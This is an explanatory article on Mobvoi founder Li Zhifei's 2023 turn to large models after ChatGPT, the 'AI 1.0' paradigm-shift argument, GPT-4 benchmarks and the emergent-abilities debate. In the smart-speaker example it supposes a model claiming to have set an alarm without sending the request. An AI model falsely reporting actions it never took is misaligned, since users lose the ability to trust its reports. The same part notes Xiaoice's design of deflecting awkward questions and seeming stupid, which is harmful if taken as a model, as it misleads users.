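# Li Zhifei's response to ChatGPT in 2023 and his view of large models as a break with earlier AI

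## Who Li Zhifei is and how he responded to ChatGPT

Li Zhifei is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur who worked on machine translation at Google and left to found the voice-technology company Mobvoi in 2012. In February 2023, less than three months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, he announced that he would build a Chinese OpenAI. That April, Mobvoi released its own large model, Sequence Monkey (序列猴子). A large model, usually called 大模型 in Chinese, is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text or other data and then use for many tasks. After a decade of selling products built with older methods, Li came to see large models as a paradigm shift, meaning a change in his field's basic methods and standards of success. Much of what he said in those months reached English readers through reporters, some of whom quoted him while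 others only paraphrased him.

### From Google Translate to smartwatches

Li, who comes from Hunan province, specialised in language technology well before he had a company. In China Money Network's *Google-Backed Mobvoi Dreams Of Powering Smart Hardware Revolution*, an interview from about 2017, he traced his interest in speech recognition to 2005, when he was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. He finished his doctorate in computer science in 2010. Qu reports in a South China Morning Post profile, *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave*, that he joined Google as a research scientist that May. He worked on Google Translate there, and Huang (2024) also names him as one of the main developers of Joshua, an open-source translation program, in *"AIGC First Stock" failed to shine on debut*.

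Li returned to China in 2012 because he thought people would rather talk to their phones than type on them. The name Mobvoi combines "mobile" and "voice"; in Chinese the company is called 出门问问 (Chumen Wenwen). Sequoia Capital and ZhenFund invested at the start, and Google invested later. The first product was an app similar to Apple's Siri. In *歷史、重組及公司架構*, the history chapter of its 2024 Hong Kong listing document, Mobvoi describes the system it began building in 2013 as a chain of signal processing, speech recognition, natural language processing, and search and recommendation. Roughly, the first part cleans up the sound, the second turns it into text, the third works out what the user wants, and the last finds an answer.

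People had to find the app, download it and press a button before they could say anything, so Li put the assistant into things people already wore. Nokia was laying off staff in Beijing, so Mobvoi hired its engineers, and in 2015 it released a smartwatch, the TicWatch. It later released speakers and a rear-view mirror for cars.

Li thought an AI company that sold its technology to other businesses would end up in a price war, possibly against giants such as Baidu and Alibaba that could give the same technology away. "You have to have products and integrate the technology in the products," he told China Money Network. He also joked that he sold premium hardware "because I'm not handsome enough and my Mandarin is terrible". Mobvoi's smart speaker cost 1,399 yuan when Xiaomi's cost 299. He predicted that most devices would be voice-enabled within five or ten years, and that companies like his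 would be the natural players.

Mobvoi remained a small maker of AI hardware. Its devices earned 197.3 million yuan (about $28 million) in 2022, or 0.02 percent of the world market, according to *業務*, the business chapter of its listing document. It also still depended on business customers. Volkswagen bought $140 million of Mobvoi shares in 2017 and another $15 million in 2019, and the two companies set up a joint venture for voice systems in cars. In December 2021 they agreed to unwind most of this. Mobvoi sold its stake in the venture to Volkswagen for $15 million and bought back Volkswagen's shares for $17 million, a price that took account of the venture's value to Volkswagen. Volkswagen remained a customer and paid Mobvoi 213 million yuan in 2022, or 42.6 percent of Mobvoi's revenue, according to *AI player holds edge in Chinese language skills*, The Standard's report on Mobvoi's planned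 share sale.

Mobvoi also expanded into education in September 2020, when it bought two training companies, one teaching children to program and the other teaching English. It paid with new shares amounting to about 15 percent of Mobvoi. Early in 2022 it gave up control of the programming company and its entire stake in the English one, citing changes in the training industry. When ChatGPT appeared, Li was running a ten-year-old firm that had a real product line and one dominant client, and had already pursued several expensive plans.

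### Why ChatGPT surprised people who worked on language

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions. Users conversed with ChatGPT by typing, and it could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse improper requests. It had a million active users after five days and 100 million after two months, according to *ChatGPT 调研报告* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a report from the language-processing institute at Harbin Institute of Technology.

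The public was meeting a good chatbot. Specialists saw something odder, because their field had divided language into tasks. Zhan (2023), in *如何评估机器的语言能力*, an essay from Peking University on how to assess the language ability of machines, explains that researchers had until then tested systems on one task or a bundle of separate tasks, each with a data format of its own. ChatGPT presupposed neither the type of task nor the format. If a person could put the question in writing, the model could respond to it. (Li would later count the task-by-task way of working as part of "AI 1.0", a label that people in the Chinese industry gave in 2023 to everything before large models.)

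Many specialists had also doubted the method. *My Early Encounters with AI* (2024) recalls that in 2020 the most popular language model was still BERT, a much smaller system from Google, and that most people reasoned from their experience with image recognition. In that field, a bigger network and more data stopped helping past a certain size. A single general model that could handle tasks in many domains seemed even further off, and most people did not believe in "large models" at all, a view that was hard to reconcile with ChatGPT.

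People in the Chinese field reacted strongly to ChatGPT. Wang Shijin, a vice president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, told Jiazi Light Year (2024) that the company had immediately organised its staff to try it and that "everyone was amazed". He was looking back a year later, so his account is weaker evidence than the March 2023 Harbin report. In that report, Che and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT had shown a possible route to solving natural language processing, and that people regarded it as a solid step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

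ChatGPT caused surprise, but people disagreed about what it was. Mackenzie (2023) reported in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* that many users thought ChatGPT had passed the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, and had made the test obsolete. Zhan thought the test would stay valid for these models until people truly understood natural language.

Mobvoi's more practical problem was that a general conversational model could handle the language processing in its assistant without separate engineering for each task. The assistant depended on a chain of specialised parts, and language processing was the one closest to Li's own training.

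### The large model Mobvoi had already built

Li's company, Mobvoi, had already developed a large model in 2020, called UCLAI (universal Chinese language AI), which could understand and generate text. KrASIA's *Sequence Monkey*, an article about the 2023 model, presents UCLAI as a response to GPT-3. That is consistent with the timing, since OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a large language model, in May 2020. KrASIA calls for some caution, though, because it also gives Volkswagen's payments to Mobvoi as 2.13 billion yuan, ten times the figure in The Standard and four times Mobvoi's total revenue. Mobvoi's interest in machine-generated content also predates GPT-3 if Zhang (2024), in *AIGC's first share is here*, is right that the company began making such products at the end of 2019.

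Mobvoi's list of milestones includes UCLAI in 2020 and an "upgrade" to Sequence Monkey in 2023, which makes the work look like one continuous project. But according to Huang, Mobvoi found the model hard to commercialise, stopped investing in it, turned to narrower products such as a voice-over tool and a digital presenter for videos, and restarted only when generative AI took off.

Huang's version is more believable. A company selling shares on the strength of its large model has good reason to leave out a gap in the work, and the sales figures suggest why there might have been one. According to The Standard, Mobvoi's revenue from generative AI was 496,000 yuan in 2020, which would not have paid for much of a research team. By 2022, with the narrower tools on sale, it had grown to a substantial 40 million yuan, though that was still only 8 percent of the company's income.

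None of these accounts quotes Li on the decision to stop, so the commercial reason is Huang's explanation. Li had tried a large model early, when most of the field did not believe in them. If Huang is right, Li dropped it because he could not sell it. In that case, he would have been reacting to the demand shown by ChatGPT's 100 million users at least as much as to its technique.

### What he said between December 2022 and May 2023

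Zhang wrote in April 2024 that Li had kept quiet in public for some years, then began to speak out often once the wave of large models arrived. By then he was writing regularly about AI on a WeChat account, where he described himself as a large-model entrepreneur exploring AGI and ways to make money from it.

The evidence for what Li was doing in December 2022 and January 2023 is indirect. In May, the month after Sequence Monkey's launch, the South China Morning Post published an interview in which he said, "In fact, I have been quite hard-working in the past five months." Counting back five months gives December, just after ChatGPT came out. Five months is a round number, so this date is approximate, but the remark suggests he started well before he announced anything.

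In February, Li declared his intention to create a Chinese version of OpenAI, according to an April report by TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology. The report doesn't give the exact day, and it paraphrases Li rather than quoting him, so it is unclear whether he meant a research laboratory, a product like ChatGPT or a company of comparable ambition.

Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food-delivery giant Meituan, also used the phrase on 13 February, when he posted that he wanted to build a Chinese OpenAI. Lu and Liu (2023), in *Meituan Co-Founder Comes Out of Retirement to Set Up China's OpenAI*, reported the same day that Wang had retired in 2020. According to TechNode, he would put in $50 million for a quarter of the company and keep the other three quarters for the researchers he meant to hire, and he claimed that a "top VC" had already pledged $230 million. He also changed his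 social media signature from "learning crypto" to "learning artificial intelligence".

TechNode's *Who's who* (2023) quotes Wang as writing that month, "I do not understand AI technology currently, and I'm trying to learn." Li, by contrast, had a doctorate in the subject, an existing team and an abandoned model to go back to, but he lacked Wang's money. Mobvoi's research and development budget for 2022 was 119 million yuan (about $17 million), roughly a third of what Wang proposed to spend from his own pocket.

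By the end of March, the rush was big enough that TechNode published a guide to it. The guide lists six founders, including Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, whose venture was called Project AI 2.0. Li is not on the list, probably because it covers people starting new ventures and his company was a decade old. One of the listed founders, Zhou Bowen, who had run the AI unit of the retailer JD, disliked the slogan. He wrote that China's answer to ChatGPT "doesn't necessarily need an OpenAI imitator".

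Li's next dated statement came on 20 April, at the press conference launching Sequence Monkey. He said, again in TechNode's paraphrase, that the model had tens of billions of parameters, the numbers set during training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI the same month, but Li does not mention regulation or AI risk in the remarks reported by TechNode, the South China Morning Post and TMTPost, a Chinese technology news outlet.

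In the May interview, Li talked about himself. According to Qu, he used to wake at eight on weekdays and often stay in bed a while longer. "Now I immediately get up and start working," he said. This is good evidence that he was excited but poor evidence about the technology, because he was a chief executive with a month-old product to promote.

His strongest statement of commitment appears in TMTPost's *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (2023), published on 23 June, which quotes him as saying that large models "may be the last thing I do all in" but gives no date for the conversation. The English is a rough translation that turns Mobvoi's name into "UM Question", so the exact wording is less reliable than the general meaning, which is that he expected large models to be the last venture he would commit to fully.

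He also told TMTPost that Mobvoi needed no outside financing for its research, because its businesses apart from large models burned little money. That claim is hard to accept as it stands. Mobvoi applied on 30 May to sell shares in Hong Kong, reportedly hoping to raise $200 million to $300 million, according to Caixin's *Chinese ChatGPT Rival Mobvoi Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2023). It had reported holding 40.25 million yuan in cash, under $6 million, at the end of 2022.

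## The claim that large models ended the "AI 1.0" era

"AI 1.0" is the Chinese industry's label for the period before large models, when a team built a separate system for each task, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, with its own training data and usually its own model. Because the distinction is based on generality, AI 1.0 includes most of the deep learning of the 2010s, which people also called a revolution.

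It is uncertain whether Li Zhifei used the phrase. It does not appear in the paraphrases of his February announcement and launch remarks in TechNode's *Google-backed Mobvoi rolls out ChatGPT rival* (2023), or in his quoted comments about getting up earlier and going "all in". His decisions fit the idea well, but the wording comes from the industry, and it would be a mistake to quote him as saying it in a particular month.

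Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, used the term "AI 1.0" in a *People's Daily* interview (2025). He applied it to "the four dragons" (a nickname for four Chinese computer-vision companies), along with deep-learning and self-driving firms. He said that older AI did "only one little sliver" of what a brain does, and that ChatGPT was the first system to show something general. His "AI 2.0" is also a business forecast. When he launched 01.AI in July 2023, he predicted through his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures (2023), that developers would rewrite existing software and interfaces, and that the opportunity for new platforms would be ten times that of the mobile internet. Someone could accept Lee's account of the technology and still think this forecast is far too high.

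Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who founded a chatbot company, had already called the same development "AI 3.0" in December 2022. He doesn't identify the first two waves in the remarks translated in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT: China's AI Researchers React* (2022). He may have meant hand-written rules and then networks trained for single tasks, in which case Lee's 1.0 would be roughly Huang's 2.0. Huang used a new number because he thought the gap between research and usable products had shrunk.

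### One spoken request in an older assistant and in a large model

As an invented example, suppose someone tells a smart speaker, "Wake me at six if it rains tomorrow." The older design in this example is generic and is not meant to describe how any Mobvoi product worked.

In the older assistant, speech recognition first turns the sound into text. An intent classifier then picks the type of request from a fixed list written by engineers, such as "set alarm", "get weather" or "play music". Other people labelled sample sentences to train the classifier. The request belongs to two of these types, but the classifier picks only one. If it picks "set alarm", a slot filler searches the sentence for the details an alarm needs and finds a time (six) and a date (tomorrow). The alarm form has no slot for weather, so "if it rains" is lost and the alarm will ring even if the morning is dry. Dialogue rules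 check that the form is complete, perhaps ask whether the user meant morning or evening, and set the alarm. A template supplies the reply, "Alarm on for 6 a.m. tomorrow", and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

Engineers can fix this by adding a "conditional alarm" type, with a slot for the condition, more labelled sentences and a rule that checks the weather service. Requests such as "wake me at six unless it's raining" or "half an hour earlier if the roads are icy" then require more work. Errors also pass down the chain. If the recogniser transcribes "rains" as "trains", the later parts receive only the wrong word. But the system tends to fail the same way every time, so an engineer can find the faulty part.

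A large model receives the same text and short descriptions of two tools, a weather service and an alarm. It writes a request for the forecast for six tomorrow. Ordinary software runs that request and returns the result. If the forecast is rain, the model writes a second request to set the alarm. Then it composes a reply. The developers don't have to list the intents, label the slots or do extra engineering to handle "unless". They still need a speech recogniser (unless the model takes in sound directly), the weather service, the alarm, the software that carries out the model's requests and software that speaks the reply.

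The large model's mistakes are harder to predict. It might tell the user that it has set an alarm without having sent the request. It has to decide whether a 40 percent chance counts as rain. It will probably check the forecast at bedtime, though the user may have cared about the actual weather at six. Checking again just before six takes a third tool, which the model can use only if the manufacturer has supplied it. ChatGPT had no such tools when it came out, so it couldn't set the alarm.

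### The argument in four steps

The argument that this difference marks the end of an era has four premises, and Li's quoted remarks from 2023 support only part of the last one.

1. One general model can replace many narrow ones. (Mobvoi made this claim about its own products in 2024. As Li's view in 2023 it is a reconstruction.)
2. The model can do things that nobody trained it to do. (Reconstructed.)
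3. The data, code and skills that older AI companies built up therefore lose much of their value. (Reconstructed.)
4. Such a company must rebuild itself around large models. (Li stated his own commitment to large models. The general rule is a reconstruction.)

### Did one model replace many?

Mobvoi's *Global Offering* (2024), the English prospectus for its share sale, gives a fairly specific version of the first premise. Before Sequence Monkey, the company's voice-over tool used one kind of model to recognise speech and another to produce it. Its digital-presenter tool needed models for speech, the avatar and computer vision, and its writing tool ran on UCLAI, the company's 2020 text model. Afterwards, all three tools ran on Sequence Monkey. Mobvoi wrote that maintaining so many models had been expensive and that one weak part could spoil the steps after it, which is the same "trains" problem.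 It also reported more natural speech and better-matched mouth movements, but these are a seller's descriptions, not test results.

Li Di, the chief executive of Xiaoice, a chatbot company that Microsoft spun off, doubted in December 2022 that ChatGPT was such a dramatic change. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said it was a fine-tuning, or further training, of the previous model. "Even OpenAI defined it as GPT3.5, not GPT4," he said. GPT-3 and the Go program AlphaGo had also surprised people, he said, but not much had changed afterwards. Wu Jun, a former Google researcher and Tencent vice president, also denied that ChatGPT was a breakthrough. In an April 2023 talk summarised in 21CTO's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*, he placed it in a line of language models going back decades.

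They were right about where large models came from. The transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, grew out of machine-translation research at Google in 2017, five years after Li Zhifei had gone back to China. This design lets a network weigh each word of a passage against the others. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one large transformer could take on a new task from an instruction or a few examples, and a 2023 essay on large models in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* treats it as the milestone. ChatGPT added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. Mobvoi's prospectus lists the transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT as successive steps.

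But all this mostly changes the date of the break. The claim is that *large models* ended AI 1.0, so if GPT-3 was the decisive one, the era ended in 2020 and much of the industry noticed late. Mobvoi would be an odd case, since it built UCLAI that same year. In *ChatGPT：从技术创新到范式革命* (2023), a paper in a Chinese science-policy journal, Zhang Hui, Liu Peng and colleagues similarly judged ChatGPT incremental within OpenAI's own series but a breakthrough compared with rival products.

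Wu traces a long line of language models, but their role also changed along the way. In an older assistant, a language model could be a small component that helped the speech recogniser choose "rains" over "trains". In the newer design, it does nearly everything between the recogniser and the voice. The method therefore changed, even if every step was gradual.

A paradigm shift also requires a change in standards, and the best evidence of one comes from Huang Minlie. He said the InstructGPT models, close relatives of ChatGPT, were unimpressive on academic benchmarks and might even be a step backwards, yet the data from real users was amazing. He concluded that chasing new benchmarks wasted resources. If he was right, researchers had been judging systems by the wrong measure, which is a more serious problem than losing to a better system.

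Li Di also doubted that ChatGPT would bring immediate business or disruption, partly because its answers could look logical but be nonsense. He cited a screenshot in which ChatGPT said the hero of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* married his own grandmother. His forecast held up well for China in the short term. In June 2023, TMTPost still described Chinese models as being at the stage of launch events and not yet ready to sell. His complaint about nonsense is weaker as a long-term objection, because ChatGPT was only a few weeks old when he made it.

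Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, gave a general reply to objections of this kind in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He argued that important new technologies tend to be bad at what mattered to the previous generation and good at something else. He compared asking a language model for very precise retrieval to asking whether an Apple II, an early home computer, could match a mainframe's uptime. His reply works for drafting an advert but less well for an alarm clock, whose value lies mostly in doing exactly the same thing every morning. His analogy is also consistent with mainframes remaining in use for another 20 years.

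Evidence of displacement since then favours the first premise for the middle of the chain. By January 2024, Li Di himself had a registered "Xiaoice Large Model". According to TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* (2024), Xiaoice was also gradually moving an assistant on Oppo phones to large models. In Mobvoi's *Annual Report 2025*, Li Zhifei describes TicNote, a recording device with a single AI agent that summarises conversations, picks out the main points and writes new material from them. An AI 1.0 company would probably have built those functions separately.

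Even OpenAI still uses a specialised part for conversation by voice and another part to work out the answer. The voice models that it introduced for ChatGPT in July 2026 let users interrupt and pause naturally, but they pass queries on to the company's best text models, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). The older assistant used a collection of classifiers and rules to work out the answer, whereas ChatGPT uses a general model.

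These are companies' accounts of their own products, and a count of the intent classifiers still running in cars and call centres would be better evidence. General models seem to have become the normal starting point for new language products, but they may well not have replaced most of the old ones.

### Abilities nobody trained for

The second premise is about emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, even though nobody trained for them directly. Lee relied heavily on this idea. In July 2023, Sinovation Ventures set out three levels for Chinese models and placed most companies on the first, below the threshold of "emergence".

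Looking back in January 2024, Li Di told TMTPost that many people had wrongly expected abilities to keep emerging as models grew and AGI to arrive quickly, which he said "goes against scientific laws". Other Chinese researchers objected more broadly. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes scientists who doubt that a "big data, small task" approach can reach human capabilities. Song-Chun Zhu, in an interview summarised in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, wanted China to explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from little data.

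Most of this is an argument about AGI, and the end of AI 1.0 requires much less. A model only has to handle "wake me at six if it rains" without anyone preparing a data set of conditional alarms. Even if Zhu is entirely right about the route to general intelligence, a company that sells intent classifiers would still be in trouble. The premise needs careful wording, because a large model was trained on an enormous number of sentences containing "if" and "unless", so its training did cover the skill in some sense. But it had no labelled training for that particular job, which is the part that used to cost companies money.

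### What the older companies still had

In the alarm example, the list of intents, the labelled sentences, the slot definitions, the dialogue rules and the reply templates lose value under the third premise. These assets took years to accumulate and were a large part of what made a voice company hard to copy. The speech technology, the device, the connections to other services and the customers keep more of their value.

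Much carried over at Mobvoi itself. It launched Sequence Monkey with four assistants, for writing, drawing, dubbing and avatar video, and it already sold tools for three of those jobs. Those older tools had about 3 million users in 2022, according to Mobvoi. The older car business also still brought in money. The intellectual-property contract with its main automotive client brought in another 138.8 million yuan in 2023, or 27.4 percent of that year's revenue, before it ended in June. A new carmaker client brought in only 4 million yuan that year. The drop fits the third premise but isn't a clean test of it, because the big contract followed the unwinding of Mobvoi's partnership with Volkswagen and was never likely to recur.

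Xiaoice weakens the premise further, at least for the first year. Li Di said in January 2024 that Xiaoice supplied more than 60 percent of the in-car conversation systems at China's top ten car brands. His figure doesn't separate old systems from new ones, but it suggests that carmakers had not dropped their suppliers. Some of the older skill lay in judging how to handle a conversation, and a new model doesn't make that obsolete. Xiaoice's designers, for instance, gave a very low score to flatly refusing an awkward question, as most chatbots do. They preferred that the system change the subject and, if the user persisted, seem stupid rather than challenging.

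SenseTime's *AI 大模型市场研究报告（2023）*, a market report, adds that vendors already able to build large models were beginning to show an advantage from their earlier work. SenseTime was one of the four dragons and sells large models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The advantage it describes also comes from starting early on large models, which is different from owning a lot of labelled data for older models.

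Li Di described large models as a "basic capability", expensive but neither scarce nor technically hard to obtain, which is more awkward for Li Zhifei. By late May 2023, China already had at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters, according to a state-backed institute cited by TechNode. If Li Di was right, the third premise would be true but of little help to Mobvoi, because large models could wipe out an older company's advantage without giving it a new one.

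### Rebuilding around large models, or building one

The fourth premise conflates two decisions that a company can make separately: whether to redesign its products around large models and whether to train a large model of its own. Li's promise of a Chinese OpenAI committed him to training one, which costs far more.

Zhou Ming, the founder of the language-model company Longboat, said in April 2023 that it was not suitable for start-ups to "chase large models and burn money", according to China Daily's *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (2023). He recommended that they spend several tens of millions of yuan on a model, tailor services to customers and find a niche. That advice would have suited a company of Mobvoi's size.

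Huang Minlie made the opposing case in December 2022, arguing that China needed its own large models because OpenAI kept its key model closed and offered only remote access. Lee extended the argument to open models from abroad. He warned through Sinovation Ventures that their owners might withdraw them, raise the price or restrict them by region, and that a company that depended on one would see the results without understanding the process. So 01.AI chose what it called the hardest path and trained its own model.

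Less than two years later, Lee was building on another company's model. In March 2025 he told Bloomberg, according to 01.AI's account of the interview (2025), that the Chinese company DeepSeek had supplied something like the kernel of Windows, the core that programs run on. 01.AI would supply the equivalent of the rest of the operating system and the applications. He said a good model could not do much for a business without software to connect it to the company's own knowledge and build applications on top. He expected the Chinese market for large models to narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The fear of foreign dependence had been a good reason for China to have its own models, but not for every company to have one, and it was a much weaker reason for a firm like 01.AI once DeepSeek was available.

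Li Zhifei's later statements support the broader reading of the premise. In his chairman's statement for 2025, he wrote about turning Mobvoi into an "AI-native" organisation, with AI agents taking part in its coding, meetings and decisions. This goes further than putting a new model into old products, and it is his clearest statement that a company should rebuild itself. However, he wrote it three years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what he believed in early 2023. The same report attributes part of a fall in software sales to clients who put off buying because large models were changing so fast.

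## How he judged GPT-4 and his own model, and what came of the plan

OpenAI raised the standard by releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, five weeks before Li launched his own model, Sequence Monkey. His opinion of GPT-4 is hard to establish, because neither TechNode nor KrASIA quoted him on it when reporting on Sequence Monkey. The OpenAI model in TechNode's comparison was GPT-3, which was nearly three years old by then.

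Other Chinese developers did describe the gap. In a survey of AI practitioners that Liu, Suhoi and Zhao compiled for Jiazi Light Year in early 2024, Zeng Guoyang, chief technology officer of the start-up ModelBest (面壁智能), recalled his company's meetings when ChatGPT appeared. He and his colleagues felt "at least a year or more behind ChatGPT" and could not work out how OpenAI had trained it. The gap with GPT-4 was presumably larger. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI, released his company's first ChatGLM chat application on the same day as GPT-4. He had known OpenAI was working on a new model, but not when it would arrive.

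### What GPT-4 scored

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 70 percent. On school-level maths problems the scores were 92 and 57 percent. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 points out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. (Later models have far surpassed these results.)

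OpenAI said GPT-4's bar exam score would put it in about the top 10% of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) objected that this ranking relied on February sittings, which attract many people who have already failed the exam. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. The choice of comparison group changes GPT-4's ranking but doesn't affect its 85-point lead over GPT-3.5.

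OpenAI also had MMLU translated into other languages. GPT-4 scored 80.1 percent in Mandarin, ten points more than GPT-3.5 scored in English. For someone planning a Chinese OpenAI, this was probably the most worrying result in the report. A translated test measures little knowledge of Chinese law or literature, but the score suggests that a Chinese company could not rely on the language alone to stay ahead. The absence of OpenAI's services from mainland China gave it better protection.

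### Sequence Monkey at its launch

Li announced in April 2023 that Sequence Monkey had tens of billions of parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but the smaller number doesn't by itself show that it was a worse model. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on far more text than GPT-3 had received, and it scored about 67.5 percent on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9 percent. A model of Sequence Monkey's size could therefore have been much better or much worse than GPT-3, depending largely on its training data, which neither TechNode nor KrASIA describes.

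KrASIA lists the model's abilities as knowledge, dialogue, mathematics, logic, reasoning and planning, and adds that it could support image generation, 3D content, voice synthesis and speech recognition. Neither launch report gives a test score, and Mobvoi appears to have published no measured comparison with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at the time. It could have run one, since the MMLU benchmark had been public since 2020. iFlytek, by contrast, announced that October that its model beat ChatGPT in Chinese and was comparable in English on 48 tasks. iFlytek was promoting its own product, but outsiders could try to check the claim.

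### The conversation that lasted until two in the morning

Li gave his fullest judgement of Sequence Monkey when he recalled for Liu and colleagues the night a new version came out in April 2023. He chatted with it until two in the morning, and it fluently answered complex problems involving mathematics, dialogue and several steps of reasoning. Its answers made him think it might be capable of "second-order logic deduction", though Mobvoi had never intentionally trained it to do this. He called it "a cognitive model", different from every AI system the company had built before, and said that "maybe I can never fully understand it". He still wanted to know why it worked, and spoke of proposing hypotheses and running experiments.

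Here Li states in his own words the second premise of the paradigm-shift argument, that a large model can do things nobody trained it to do. But he said this about nine months after the event, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought in April 2023.

"Second-order logic" is the translation's English, and it could mean two things. In formal logic, a first-order statement generalises about individual things, as in "every watch in this shop has a battery". A second-order statement generalises about properties or relations, as in "there is some property that all these watches have and no phone has". If Li meant this, he was making a precise and rather surprising claim. But he had just mentioned multi-step reasoning, so he more likely meant only building one inference on another.

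The adjective in "cognitive model" may not have carried much theory. iFlytek sold its rival product as a "cognitive large model", so the word was already part of the industry's sales vocabulary. Li's contrast with his earlier systems is more informative, because he had spent a decade building them.

One long conversation can show that a model is able to produce certain answers. If Li had kept the transcript, other people could have checked the answers, since a tired reader can miss a bad step in a fluent proof. But the conversation can't show how often the model would fail on similar problems, or that it worked the answers out, because the same puzzles or similar ones may have been in its training text.

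Li knew what his team had deliberately trained, so his surprise is stronger evidence than an ordinary user's. But the training text may have covered a skill that the developers "never intentionally trained". OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included some of the practice problems for the school maths test on which it scored 92 percent. Li could have run a better experiment by giving several versions of Sequence Monkey new problems with invented names and rules, then counting the errors.

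Zeng recalled that in February 2023 he paid out of his own pocket to have 260 dialogues labelled. He trained a model on them and was surprised that it behaved somewhat like ChatGPT. He took this as a sign that he was heading in the right direction, and concluded that he needed more dialogues and a larger model.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about the kind of surprise Li described. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared models of different sizes on the same tasks. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Sequence Monkey, with tens of billions of parameters, was about the size at which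 such jumps had appeared, so Li's impression was at least plausible. But to call the ability emergent, he would also have needed a smaller model that failed on the same problems.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the score from 11 to 35 percent, and raising it to 0.99 raises the score to 90 percent. Steady improvement in the model can therefore look like a leap in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, most of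 the leap disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

This objection applies to Li's night with the new version. Someone chatting with a model mostly notices whether the whole answer is right, so a modest improvement over the previous version could easily have felt like a new kind of mind. But the objection doesn't make the ability unreal, because a model that gets nine in ten long answers right is far more useful than one that gets one in ten right, even if it improved gradually.

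Later studies have complicated both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they predicted text well enough, even under scores that gave partial credit. A smaller model could cross the same threshold with enough training. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that identical models trained from different random starting points could split into some that learned a task and some that did not. A jump between two models may therefore be partly luck, which would weaken any conclusion drawn from a single model.

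*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) reports the finding least favourable to Li. Based on more than 1,000 experiments, it explains the supposed emergent abilities as a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, with no need to assume a separate ability to reason. The models tested dated from roughly the same period as Sequence Monkey. Newer models can carry out long deductions, but developers now deliberately train models on reasoning problems and reward correct answers, so the newer models' success doesn't show whether Sequence Monkey had acquired deduction without being taught it.

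### The Hong Kong listing

Mobvoi's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 24 April 2024, a year after the launch. Mobvoi (2024) priced them at HK$3.80, near the bottom of its HK$3.70 to HK$4.10 range, and raised HK$321 million (about $41 million) before expenses, far less than it had reportedly hoped for in 2023. Small investors applied for 117 times the shares first set aside for them, but institutions and other large buyers in the international part of the offering applied for only 1.58 times the shares available to them. Li held his 25.2 percent stake through a company called Mobvoi AGI Limited.

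Mobvoi's share sale raised HK$267 million after expenses, or roughly 247 million yuan. That was less than half the cost of training GPT-4, which was by then a year old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April 2023 that training it cost more than $100 million.

Mobvoi's AI tools business was growing, though. The company's revenue fell to 162.7 million yuan in the first half of 2024, from 261.8 million a year earlier, because a large car-software contract had ended. Without that contract, the earlier figure would have been 123 million, according to Mobvoi's *Interim Report 2024* (2024), so the rest of the company grew by about a third. Tools for generating content brought in 56.7 percent of revenue, up from 8 percent in 2022. Customers were paying for dubbing and digital presenters, but that doesn't show that Mobvoi needed to train the model behind them itself.

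### Giving up training

According to an employee, Mobvoi largely gave up training large models in early 2024. If that is right, it did so around the time of its listing, when it was telling investors that it would keep investing in Sequence Monkey. Both statements can be true, since a company can stop training big new models and still adjust an old one, but investors would have wanted to know if that was what Mobvoi meant.

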